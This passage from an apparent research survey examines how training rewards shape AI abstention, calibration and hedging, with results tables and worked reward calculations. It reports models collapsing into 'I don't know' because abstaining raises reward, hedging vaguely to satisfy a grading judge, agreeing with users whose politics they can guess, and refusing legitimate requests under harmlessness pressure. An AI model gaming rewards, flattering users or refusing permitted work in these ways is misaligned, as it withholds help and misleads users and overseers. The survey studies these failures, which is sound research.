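The 4,096-token limit on responses probably contributed to the surge. At the start of training, the model hit this limit on about 25% of easy puzzles and 90% of hard ones. An unfinished response lost at least 5 points, half the penalty for a wrong answer. Even if every finished answer had been right, attempting an easy puzzle would have lost at least 0.5 points on average, so "I don't know" scored better. Later the model wrote shorter responses and nearly always finished them, which made easy puzzles worth attempting.

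A model can recover like this only if it keeps making some attempts. The team drew eight responses to each puzzle and compared each reward with the group's average. If all eight are abstentions, they all score 0 and the model learns nothing from them. When a model attempts a puzzle 3% of the time, 22% of groups contain at least one attempt, compared with fewer than 1% when it attempts the puzzle 0.1% of the time.

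In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) describe this as a race between attempts getting better and safe replies crowding them out. They studied training that always rewards one reply, such as "I don't know", and rewards an attempt only if it passes a check. In their main task, a logic exercise, the guaranteed reward went to an unproved claim. The expected reward for an attempt started 5% below the guaranteed reward. In all four runs with a real check, attempts became rarer and then recovered, reaching 68% to 85% on the relevant problems. In four control runs, attempts were rewarded at random at the model's initial success rate, so getting better did not increase the reward, and attempts nearly disappeared in all four.

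The same race could explain why the puzzle model recovered with a penalty of 10 but not with 20, where it would have needed to be right more than 95% of the time. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest starting with generous rewards for attempts and cutting them once the model has improved. On a harder version of the logic exercise, three runs with this schedule kept the share of attempts at 67% or higher, while runs that used the final rewards from the start ended at 47% or lower. For abstention, the equivalent would be to start with a small wrong-answer penalty and raise it later.

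One might expect the KL penalty to prevent a collapse, since it holds the policy close to a reference model that answers most questions. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show why it may not. In their simplified model, the policy answers a question with probability $\sigma(v)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $v$ is an adjustable number that starts at the reference model's value, $v_0$. If the answer has probability $p$ of being right, training pushes $v$ by

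$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\Big[(1+\lambda)p - \lambda - \beta\,(v - v_0)\Big].$$

The first part of the bracket is the expected gain from answering, and the last term is the KL penalty's pull back toward the reference model. Both are multiplied by $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$, which approaches zero as the model stops answering, so the pull weakens when it is needed to bring the model back.

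The total KL penalty for moving away from the reference model is also small. If the reference model answers 88% of the time, a policy that always abstains has a KL divergence from it of about 2.1. With $\beta = 0.01$, the KL penalty is 0.02 points per question. A model that is right 60% of the time and faces a penalty of 3 for wrong answers loses 0.6 points per answer on average, which is far more than the KL penalty for always abstaining.

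If the model could adjust $v$ separately for each question, it would learn the right threshold. In practice, questions share the same internal features, so training the model to abstain on hard questions also pushes it to abstain on easy ones. Che and colleagues find that for a collapse to happen, answering everything must also lose points on average. As the model stops answering, its average training reward then rises from a negative value toward zero, which looks like progress. In their experiments with language models, the penalty made the models stop answering questions they could still solve, within ten training steps. In a single run, a 7-billion-parameter model eventually started answering again.

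Standard GRPO can cancel the effect of the penalty's size because it divides by the group's standard deviation. If one response in a group of eight is an answer and the other seven are abstentions, a right answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and a wrong one gets −2.65. When answers are this rare, training favors answering whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, even if the developer chose a penalty meant to require 90%. Mohamadi's team avoided this by subtracting the group's average without dividing by the standard deviation.

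### Mathematics problems

Mohamadi and colleagues also trained the larger Qwen3.5-4B on the two hardest levels of MATH, a set of competition problems. The table shows how its replies to 2,538 validation problems changed with the penalty.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Threshold | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong | Right, among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 88.5% | 0.1% | 11.4% | 88.6% |
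| 1 | 50% | 87.6% | 6.1% | 6.3% | 93.3% |
| 2 | 67% | 85.8% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 93.4% |
| 5 | 83% | 81.8% | 13.0% | 5.2% | 94.0% |
| 10 | 91% | 62.9% | 34.4% | 2.8% | 95.8% |

A penalty of 1 removes almost half of the errors and lowers the share of right answers by less than one percentage point. Raising the penalty from 5 to 10 cuts errors by another 2.5 points but right answers by 19 points. That is still worthwhile, but only just, if each error does 10 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

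A developer therefore has to choose the training penalty to suit the model's intended use. On the puzzles, the model trained without a penalty averaged 0.84 points per question when wrong answers were not penalised and −2.36 when the penalty was 20. The model trained with a penalty of 10 scored 0.56 when the penalty was 20. On MATH, the match between training and scoring penalties was looser. For instance, when the scoring penalty was 5, the model trained with a penalty of 2 scored slightly better than the one trained with 5.

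A developer with several such models can ask the most cautious one first and pass each question it abstains on to a less cautious one. On MATH, this chain got 90.0% right with an average of 1.6 queries per question, close to the 91.1% from a majority vote over 16 responses from the model trained without a penalty. It got the other 10.0% wrong, because the last model in the chain almost never abstains. Without that model, the chain got 88.5% right and 6.9% wrong, and abstained on 4.6%.

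Heavy penalties also magnify the effect of grading mistakes. Between 10% and 21% of the MATH answers graded as wrong differed from the stored answer only in notation, such as a different typesetting command for a fraction. Answer keys have errors too. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites an audit that found errors in 6.49% of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test. If that share of correct answers were marked wrong, a model that was always right would get credit about 93.5% of the time. With any penalty above about 14, it would score highest by abstaining on every question, unless it could tell which stored answers were wrong.

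### Changing the reward for abstaining

Developers can also leave the penalty at 1 and change the reward for "I don't know". In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and $a$ for an abstention. Answering then has a higher expected reward than abstaining when the probability of being right exceeds $(1+a)/2$. They trained two small models on medical exam questions with four options and an added "I don't know". Each cell shows the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

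| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Granite-3.3-2B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 49.1 / 50.8 / 0 | 60.6 / 39.3 / 0 |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 50% | 15 / 6 / 78 | 55.7 / 27 / 16 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0 / 0 / 100 | 48 / 10.3 / 41 |

The same reward that led Qwen to answer selectively led Granite to stop answering. Without the option to abstain, Granite was right 46.8% of the time and Qwen 67.5%. At a threshold of 65%, Granite would therefore score worse by answering everything than by always abstaining, and Qwen would score slightly better, which fits the condition for collapse that Che and colleagues identified. The test set had only about 100 questions, so differences of a few points mean little, but the contrast between the two models is much larger.

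Before training, only 0.03% of Granite's responses to MATH problems were "I don't know". At that rate, about one in 400 groups of eight responses contains an abstention, so training has almost no abstentions to reinforce. After training with a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, the model never abstained.

To get around this, Jha and colleagues first taught the model to abstain by replacing a random 30% of the answers in its supervised training data with "I don't know". After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5 for abstaining, the model answered 35% of questions correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 39%. The model that never abstained got 66% right and 34% wrong. Under that reward, it would earn 0.32 points per question, compared with −0.11 for the model that learned to abstain, though the researchers present their method as a way to cut errors.

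TruthRL (Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives fixed rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In *TIAR*, Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) object that these rewards treat all questions as equally difficult. Their method estimates a question's difficulty from the group of responses that GRPO samples for it. It adds $1 - 2\hat p$ to the rescaled reward of each abstention, where $\hat p$ is the share of right answers among the responses that don't abstain.

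In a group of eight with one right answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, TruthRL gives each abstention +0.38, and the adjustment raises this to +0.88. With three right answers and one wrong, the adjustment lowers it from −0.38 to −0.88. In both cases the adjustment strengthens an incentive that TruthRL already provides. The adjustment changes sign at $\hat p = 0.5$, so the threshold remains 50%. Fixed rewards already discourage abstention on easy questions, because answers to those questions are more often right.

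Pan and colleagues tested the method on AbstentionBench, which includes questions with false premises, missing information or no known answer. They measured F1, which is high when a model abstains on most of the questions where it should and few of the others. The method beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to chance. The abstract reports the best F1 in five of six categories, but the results section names only one such category for Llama 3.1 8B and two for Qwen3-8B. Each result comes from a single training run. Applying the adjustment at 30% strength made F1 and accuracy collapse, although applying it at full strength did not. The evidence that the method improves on fixed rewards is therefore weak.

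### Stating the penalty in the prompt

Telling an existing model how its answers will be scored would be much easier than training a separate model for each penalty. Mohamadi and colleagues tried this with 11 models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. In the prompts, they offered "I don't know" as a reply, stated a penalty of 1, 5, 25 or 100, and asked the model to maximize its expected score.

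On MedQA, a set of 1,273 medical questions, no model abstained at any penalty, although their error rates ranged from 6% to 36%. The models also almost never abstained on GSM8K. That is reasonable at a penalty of 1, where the threshold for answering is 50%, because they got 85% to 96% of the problems right. But at a penalty of 100 the threshold is 99%, and a model that answers everything and gets 96% right averages about −3 points per question.

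Some models did abstain more when penalised on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions on which accuracy ranged from 24% to 74%. GPT-4o abstained on 4.9% of the questions with no stated penalty and on 20.8% with a penalty of 100. DeepSeek's chat model went from 1.6% to 10.9%. These rates are still far too low on such hard questions for models that should answer only when at least 99% confident.

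The models sometimes described the risk of answering and then answered anyway. Given an ambiguous salary problem with a penalty of 5 for a wrong answer, DeepSeek-V3 wrote that the problem was ambiguous and that "I don't know" was the safest reply, then gave a wrong number.

Kalai and colleagues found that models responded more to the stakes. They recommend open rubrics, which state the scoring rule in the prompt, and tested four frontier models with them. All four abstained more as the penalty for a wrong answer rose, yet at penalties of 3 and 9 they scored worse than the zero they would have got by always abstaining. To score zero, a model must be right on 75% of the questions it answers at a penalty of 3, and on 90% at a penalty of 9, so all four were less accurate than that.

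Moon separated the effect of the threshold from that of the wording. The main experiment used 500 short factual questions and 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, taken from different stages of their training. The table gives the average abstention rate for each prompt. Every prompt stated a threshold of 75% except the first two and the one giving permission to abstain.

| Prompt | Abstention |
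|---|---|
| Question only | 4% |
| Question, and a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain" | 54% |
| Scoring rule in Kalai and colleagues' wording | 20% |
| The same rule as point penalties | 24% |
| Two paraphrases of the rule | 35% and 10% |
| Rule, and a request for brevity | 9% |
| Permission to abstain, with no threshold | 55% |
| Rule, and the "I abstain" line | 91% |

With the "I abstain" line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention in the 12 main models by 0.8 percentage points. Abstention was already at 93% with the lower threshold, so it had little room to rise. But in four other models that abstained on only 38% to 66% of questions, it rose by at most 3.4 points. Without the line, the higher threshold lowered abstention in the 12 main models by 5.5 points.

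Individual decisions were also inconsistent. Under the plain scoring rule, the models on average declined 13.5% of questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one. A model that followed the rule with a fixed estimate of its own accuracy would not do that.

The number of abstentions depends on how replies are graded. Moon's main grader, a language model, counted some replies as abstentions even though they didn't open by declining to answer. These made up 7.7% of replies under the plain scoring rule, compared with 12.7% that declared an abstention in the first sentence. A program that searches the first sentence for phrases such as "I don't know" would miss the 7.7%.

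### Why the results differ

The prompts in Mohamadi's study allowed the models to abstain, yet the models still answered nearly everything on two of the three test sets. Moon's "I abstain" line produced the opposite behavior, but it also restricted the form of the reply. It therefore shows that wording can strongly affect abstention, but not that the models had been answering because they lacked permission to abstain.

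To follow a threshold, a model must also compare it with the chance of being right. Moon tested this step by showing models one of their own answers and stating the probability that it was correct. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it perfectly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. They averaged 0.182 when the prompt posed the same choice without a question or an answer. Qwen3-14B, one of the additional models, scored 0.46 with its own answers, but with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold changed its abstention rate by only 3.4 points. Evidently, a model that can compare two stated numbers doesn't necessarily apply the comparison to its own knowledge.

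Applying the threshold outside the model helps in some cases. Moon asked each of the 12 models whether its answer was true, corrected the resulting probabilities using questions with known answers, and kept only answers above the threshold. This kept 46% of answers at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%, whereas the models with the "I abstain" line answered 7% to 9% at all three. At 50%, the external threshold also scored clearly higher. But at 75%, the method scored worse than always abstaining when Moon derived the correction from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and applied it to PopQA, which includes many obscure subjects.

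Difficulty explains part of the remaining difference between the studies. The models in Mohamadi's study abstained mainly on GPQA, where they were often wrong, and Moon's models were right on only 35% to 61% of questions when they had to answer. But difficulty doesn't make models follow the rule. Moon cites a study by Kumaran and colleagues in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a stated threshold of 10%. On GPQA, the same model abstained on only 21% at a threshold of 99%. The test questions differed, but the results show that the same model can abstain far too often in one setting and far too rarely in another.

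The penalties in such tests also have to be large enough to discourage guessing. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) gives models multiple-choice questions with the right option removed. The prompts offer 4 points for a right answer and deduct 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one. Even the largest deduction sets the threshold for answering at only 33% confidence, so a model that is 40% sure of one of the remaining options follows the scoring rule by guessing.

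Models may also differ in how they respond to stakes. On difficult factual questions, Moon's four finished open models scored lower at thresholds of 75% and 90% than they would have by always abstaining, as Kalai's frontier models had. Unlike Kalai's models, none of the four abstained detectably more at the higher threshold. The models in Mohamadi's study all date from 2025 or earlier, and none of the three studies tested the frontier models released in late 2026, which may respond differently.

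### Training one model for every penalty

If prompts alone don't work, developers could train a model to respond to a penalty stated in the prompt. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on MATH this way, with penalties drawn at random from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Its abstention rate rose with the stated penalty, but only by 8 percentage points over the whole range, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

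A model that ignores the stated penalty can still do fairly well in this training. Its average reward is the same as if every wrong answer carried a penalty of 3.6 points, the average of the five penalties, so it can learn one level of caution that suits that average. A model trained with a fixed penalty of 3.6 did slightly better than the one trained with varying penalties.

Moon fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, to answer or abstain at stated thresholds of 50% and 90%, then tested it at others. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, although a lower threshold should lead to more answers. A version trained at four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose: 64% at 30%, 27% at 50% and 5% at 75%, which was not used in training. But at 75% it did no better than a model that always abstains.

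The caution OLMo had learned was also fragile. At a threshold of 75%, the model trained at two thresholds answered 1% of questions, but it answered more than 93% when Moon added a line asking for a reply of a few words. The line had a similar effect on the version trained at four thresholds.

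## Rewarding accurate statements of confidence

A developer can train a model to attach a probability to every answer and reward it for getting that probability right, instead of training it for one wrong-answer penalty. Users can then decide whether 70% is good enough. This has worked fairly well for numerical probabilities. Words such as "probably" are harder to score, and under some rewards a vague answer scores higher than an accurate one.

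### The Brier score

Suppose a model reports a probability $q$ that its answer is right. The Brier score is the squared gap between $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A smaller gap is better, so the reward is the negative of this score. If the answer's real chance of being right is $p$, the average reward is

$$-p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = -(q-p)^2 - p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when $q = p$. The Brier score is therefore a proper scoring rule, like the logarithmic score. The next table shows three possible reports when $p = 0.8$.

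| Report | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| 0.8 | −0.04 | −0.64 | −0.16 |
| 1 | 0 | −1 | −0.20 |

Claiming certainty earns more than reporting 50% here only because 1 is closer than 0.5 to the true probability of 0.8. Overstating the probability reduces the reward as much on average as understating it by the same amount. The reward therefore trains the model to express degrees of doubt without any asymmetry, and without the distortion that comes from weighting the logarithmic score.

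A similar correction works for a model that assigns probabilities to listed options and samples one. *SanSi* (2026) explains that a reward of 1 for a right option and 0 for a wrong one is highest when the model puts all its probability on one option. Subtracting the sampled option's probability from the reward makes training follow the Brier score instead. In three runs, this gave slightly better calibration than supervised training, with similar accuracy.

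### Adding calibration to the reward for right answers

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, combine the Brier score with the usual reward for correctness. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), uses the reward

$$c - (q-c)^2,$$

where $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both parts are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model can get the maximum reward by giving an answer that is sure to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. When the researchers trained a model this way, its accuracy fell to zero. With the combined reward, a model that reports its true probability earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This rises with $p$, so the best answer is the one most likely to be right.

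The logarithmic score, by contrast, can favor deliberately wrong answers. Adding it to the correctness reward gives an honest model with probability $p$ of being correct an expected reward of $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is negative when $p$ is below about 0.65, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence gets zero. Damani and colleagues tested this with a game in which the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five earlier draws. The model trained with the logarithmic score nearly always gave an invalid answer with 0% confidence, while the one trained with the Brier score guessed right 34.4% of the time. On ordinary factual questions, the logarithmic version didn't collapse into invalid answers and performed only slightly worse than the Brier version.

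In the main experiment, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of these paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer with incomplete evidence. They used GRPO with 32 responses per question, without a KL penalty or division by the group's standard deviation.

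The table compares RLCR with ordinary training on right and wrong answers. The new tasks are six test sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. To compute calibration error, the researchers sorted answers into ten groups by stated confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, new tasks | Calibration error, new tasks |
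|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Ordinary training | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Ordinary training, separate model for confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On the new tasks, ordinary training worsened calibration. *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, an article from MIT's department of electrical engineering and computer science, reports that RLCR cut calibration error by up to 90%, but that figure is for HotpotQA. On the new tasks, RLCR cut the error by about half, and reported confidence was still typically off by 21 percentage points.

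A model can have low calibration error without being able to tell its good answers from its bad ones. If it always reported its average accuracy as its confidence, its calibration error would be zero. On CommonsenseQA, for instance, the ordinarily trained model looked well calibrated only because it always claimed 85% to 100% confidence and happened to be right about 90% of the time. A better test is how often a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one. On HotpotQA, this happened 69% of the time with RLCR and 50% of the time, no better than chance, with ordinary training.

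Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from having the model write about its doubts. Asking the ordinarily trained model for the same written analysis lowered its calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the RLCR model raised its error only to 0.09.

The gains also varied with the task and the model. After training on mathematics, RLCR had a calibration error of 0.10 on that task, compared with 0.26 for ordinary training, but a separate confidence model did as well as RLCR. With Qwen3-8B instead of Qwen2.5-7B, RLCR reduced calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

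### Confidence reports or "I don't know"?

Two teams have compared RLCR with a three-way reward for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and each found its own method better. Damani and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0.5 for abstaining and 0 for a wrong answer. They then told the resulting model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, ten times RLCR's, although the two models were equally accurate. The test favored RLCR, since the other model had not been trained to report its confidence.

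Mohamadi and colleagues ran the opposite test on competition mathematics. They trained an RLCR model and compared it with the models they had trained separately for each penalty $\lambda$. For each comparison, they let the RLCR model answer only when its stated confidence reached $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$.

| Penalty $\lambda$ | Confidence threshold | RLCR abstains | Fixed-penalty model abstains | Fixed-penalty model's lead, points per 100 questions |
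|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.0% | 0.1% | −0.3 |
| 1 | 50% | 5.3% | 6.1% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 67% | 13.2% | 8.2% | 4.4 |
| 5 | 83% | 13.3% | 13.0% | 4.0 |
| 10 | 91% | 54.7% | 34.4% | 18.6 |

In theory, the two methods should score the same, because a perfectly calibrated model that applies the right threshold makes the same decisions as one that has learned the best policy for that penalty. In practice, the RLCR model's confidence reports were too coarse. It almost never stated a confidence between 67% and 83%, but it stated one between 83% and 91% for about 41% of the questions. The 91% threshold discarded those answers, even though they were right about 92% of the time and so were slightly better than abstaining at a penalty of 10. Lowering the threshold to 83% would have raised RLCR's score from about 17 to 23 points per 100 questions. That is still well below the fixed-penalty model's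 35, so the fixed-penalty model was also better at picking which questions to answer.

The Brier score gives a model little reason to fix small errors like these. Reporting 85% when the true figure is 92% lowers the score by only 0.005 points on average. With a penalty of 10 and a threshold of 91%, the same error makes the model abstain and score zero when answering would have earned 0.12 points on average. The Brier score weights every possible threshold equally, whereas training with a fixed penalty concentrates on the threshold for that penalty.

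RLCR makes more sense when an error would harm some users more than others, because one model can serve all of them. As Damani and colleagues point out, it also keeps the model attempting hard questions during training, whereas a model that has learned to abstain may stop. If the harm from an error is known and large, the evidence favors building that harm directly into the training reward.

### Do words track confidence?

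Most people see a model's doubt expressed in prose, through words like "probably" or "I think". *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) examined how models hedge when nobody asks them to state their confidence. About 75% of wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time and unhedged ones 40%, so a hedge was some evidence of error, but unhedged answers were still often wrong. Some questions left out what they referred to, so any answer involved a guess. The models mentioned the missing context or stated their assumptions in only 27 of 471 attempted answers to such questions.

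A model's wording can indicate how likely its claims are to be right. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) grouped claims two models made from memory by the confidence the models expressed. Qwen's claims were right 80% of the time with wording such as "I am confident", 42% with "I believe" or "likely", and 28% with "not sure" or "possibly". Accuracy followed the same order for Llama. But Qwen used none of these expressions in 67% of its answers, and those answers were right 59% of the time.

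Models might also use hedges in a consistent way that differs from ordinary English. If a model said "perhaps" whenever it was 90% sure, a user could learn what the word meant. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (Liu and Cohan, 2026) tested this possibility with 13 models and 11 datasets. Each model was told to answer briefly and to use at most one hedge per sentence when uncertain.

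To estimate a model's internal confidence in a sentence, they sampled more answers to the same question and had another model check how many contradicted it. If two out of ten did, the confidence was 80%. They then averaged this figure over all the sentences containing a given phrase in a dataset. This measures how consistently a model answers, not how accurately, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

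Within one dataset, each phrase corresponded to a fairly stable level of internal confidence. Using a phrase's average confidence to predict the internal confidence of new sentences gave errors of 0.08 to 0.16, depending on the model. With averages from a different dataset, the errors rose to between 0.12 and 0.29, and GPT-5's rose from 0.11 to 0.26. For several models, a phrase's average was higher on datasets where the model was more accurate, so "probably" can indicate more confidence on an easy test than on a hard one.

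The phrases also differed little from one another. Their averages within a dataset typically varied by 8% to 29% of the mean, although internal confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The order of the phrases, from least to most confident, looked consistent across datasets, with rank correlations of at least 0.68 for 11 of the 13 models. But these correlations counted "no hedge" as a phrase. When Liu and Cohan excluded it, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although it barely changed for Qwen3-1.7B. For most models, then, the presence of a hedge is a better indicator of internal confidence than the choice of hedge.

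Telling four models that they had good insight into their own uncertainty, a prompt known to bring hedges closer to human usage, made their hedging phrases even harder to tell apart. For Llama 3.1 8B, the variation between phrases fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

### Scoring what a reader can infer

One remedy is to estimate confidence as a number and then choose words to match. *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026) sorts hedges into bins five percentage points wide, using people's ratings of how confident each one sounds. A rewriting model receives 20 hedges from the bin that matches the estimated confidence. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) also rewrites an answer to match a target confidence, but its ratings come from a group of language models. Its lexicon stores a range of perceived confidence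 for each hedge because readers can interpret the same word differently. Both methods depend on an accurate original estimate, because rewriting changes only the tone.

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024) trains a model to write passages that help a reader make accurate forecasts. The reader uses each passage to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question, and a proper scoring rule grades those probabilities against the correct answer. A passage scores well if it leads the reader to an accurate forecast, whatever its wording.

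Suppose a claim has a 75% chance of being true. A reader takes "almost certainly" to mean 95%, "probably" 70% and "possibly" 40%, and learns nothing from "people have different views on this", which leaves the forecast at 50%. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, these four forecasts score on average 0.04, 0.0025, 0.1225 and 0.0625 points higher than a forecast of 75%. The vague sentence contains no error, but it scores worse than "almost certainly" because it leaves out useful information. Training a model on this score requires questions with known answers and a reader, human or simulated, who interprets hedges roughly as real users do.

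### Hedging to satisfy a judge

Many training setups use a language model to judge longer text. If the judge deducts points for false claims but never for vague ones, the model being trained can raise its score by making vaguer claims. In a description of a picture, "the awning is red or brown" is safer than "the awning is red", even when the awning is clearly red.

*ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) addresses this problem in image captioning. The judge compares the model's caption with a reference caption, lists the differences, and checks each one against the image. It classifies each error by severity, and the reward falls as errors add up. For comparison, the researchers trained models on a single overall score from 0 to 10. Those models made fewer false claims but wrote much shorter captions and left out more of what was in the image.

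The method discourages hedging in two ways. The judge's instructions treat a hedge as an error when the image clearly supports a definite claim, but allow it when the image is ambiguous. A separate program then counts words and phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "hard to tell", along with some "A or B" constructions. Each caption can include one hedge per 90 words without penalty, and every further hedge multiplies the reward by $e^{-0.1}$, or about 0.905. A caption with two extra hedges therefore keeps 82% of its reward, and one with five keeps 61%.

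With this penalty, captions contained 0.89 hedges per 100 words instead of 1.75. A 200-word caption is allowed two hedges without penalty, and at these rates it would contain 1.8 instead of 3.5, so the model seems to have learned to stay within its allowance. Accuracy did not clearly change. On 160 test images, false claims fell from 1.60 to 1.52 per caption, and missing facts rose from 0.76 to 0.80.

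The penalty could also suppress warranted doubt, because the counting program does not use the image. A 200-word caption of a foggy street would lose 26% of its reward for hedging five details that are unclear in the image. The word list also includes "about" and "around", which can describe a subject or a position as well as an estimate.

An extra hedge can even lower the reward more than a false statement. In the version of the reward that compares the two captions' errors, one more error of the worst kind lowers the reward by 0.5 divided by the number of differences the judge lists. Suppose there are ten differences, the reward before the hedge penalty is 0.6, and the model has already used all the hedges it is allowed without penalty. A false unhedged claim lowers the reward to 0.55, while a justified "possibly" lowers it to 0.543. With five differences, the false claim lowers the reward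 by 0.1, and an unhedged guess scores better on average than a hedged one if its chance of being wrong is below 57%.

The reported tests can't show whether this happened. They give the total number of hedges without separating hedges about clear details from hedges about unclear ones. They also count a claim as false only if the image contradicts it, so a confident guess about an unreadable sign doesn't count as an error. Researchers could find out by having people mark which details in each image are unclear, then checking whether the penalty removed hedges mainly from the clear ones.

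## Evasive and neutral answers on sensitive and contested questions

On contested questions, such as whether abortion should be legal, graders have no agreed answer to check a reply against, so its score depends on who rates it and what rules the developer has written. Models often set out both sides without choosing one, and they refuse some requests that could help someone do harm. A reward that heavily penalizes replies that raters disagree with or that could cause harm could produce both habits. Neutral answers may also arise because many readers like balanced answers and some developers now deliberately reward neutrality.

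### When a neutral answer scores best

In the earlier example of divided raters, a neutral reply earned nothing. Suppose instead that it earns 0.3 from every rater, while a reply that takes a side still earns 1 from each rater who agrees and $-\lambda$ from each who doesn't. If 70% of raters agree, taking the side earns $0.7 - 0.3\lambda$ on average. Raising the penalty $\lambda$ from 1 to 2 lowers this average from 0.4, which is above the neutral reply's 0.3, to 0.1, which is below it. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a reference model that gives both replies equally often, the same increase cuts the share of replies that take the side from 73% to 12%.

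In general, taking a side is better when the share of raters who agree exceeds

$$\frac{\lambda + 0.3}{\lambda + 1}.$$

The share of raters who must agree with a side before taking it scores better than a neutral reply is 65% for a penalty of 1, 77% for a penalty of 2 and 88% for a penalty of 5. For a penalty of 0.4 it is 50%, so when raters split evenly, any larger penalty makes the neutral reply better. The neutral reply can therefore score higher even when the penalty for disagreement is smaller than the reward for agreement. Where 97% of raters agree, taking their side is better until the penalty exceeds 22.

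A partisan answer can earn more reward than a neutral one if the conversation reveals what the user thinks and the raters judge the reply from that user's point of view. If 90% of the raters agree with the side the reply takes, the partisan answer earns more for any penalty below 6. The same reward can teach a model to agree with users whose politics it can guess and stay neutral with everyone else.

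### How people rate balanced answers

Real ratings show a similar asymmetry. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans for their positions on contested policies such as gun control and school vouchers. Each participant then rated four AI replies to questions adapted from Reddit posts. GPT-5.4 wrote both one-sided replies and balanced ones, which had a paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. The table gives average approval over 20 issues, on a scale from 0 to 1.

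| Reply | Approval from the conservative side | Approval from the liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| Argues the conservative side | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Argues the liberal side | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

People who share a one-sided reply's view rate it 0.06 higher than the balanced reply, and people on the other side rate it 0.21 lower. The loss is 3.5 times the gain, so the one-sided reply has the higher average only if more than 78% of raters share its view, which is close to the 77% in the example with a penalty of 2. Nobody trained a model on these ratings, but a reward model that reproduced them would favor the balanced reply on any issue where neither side has more than 78% of raters.

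Participants also strongly disliked fewer of the balanced replies than of the one-sided ones (4% compared with 14%) and strongly liked more of them (42% compared with 34%). A developer who cared only about average approval would therefore choose balanced replies, as would one who feared complaints.

Balanced replies lost more approval on some issues than on others. On abortion, the balanced reply got 26% less approval from conservatives than the reply that argued their side. Stray and colleagues attribute such drops to people who objected to any mention of the opposing view. When participants rated fairness instead of approval, balanced replies scored at most 2% lower on average than replies that took the participant's own side.

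### From refusals to safe completions

Training against harm can make a model evasive because a reply with no content contains nothing harmful. In the experiments on reshaped rewards, one version of Gemma mostly stopped answering, and PaLM 2 learned to send users to doctors and therapists. Two 2022 papers by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic address the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness. Yuan and colleagues cite both papers as examples of mixing or reweighting the two signals, and warn that too much pressure toward harmlessness makes models refuse legitimate requests.

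OpenAI trained its earlier models, including o3, either to comply fully or to refuse, depending on the intent the prompt suggested. Yuan's team showed how fragile this was with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model answered the first in full but refused the second, which sounded slightly more suspicious, in a single sentence.

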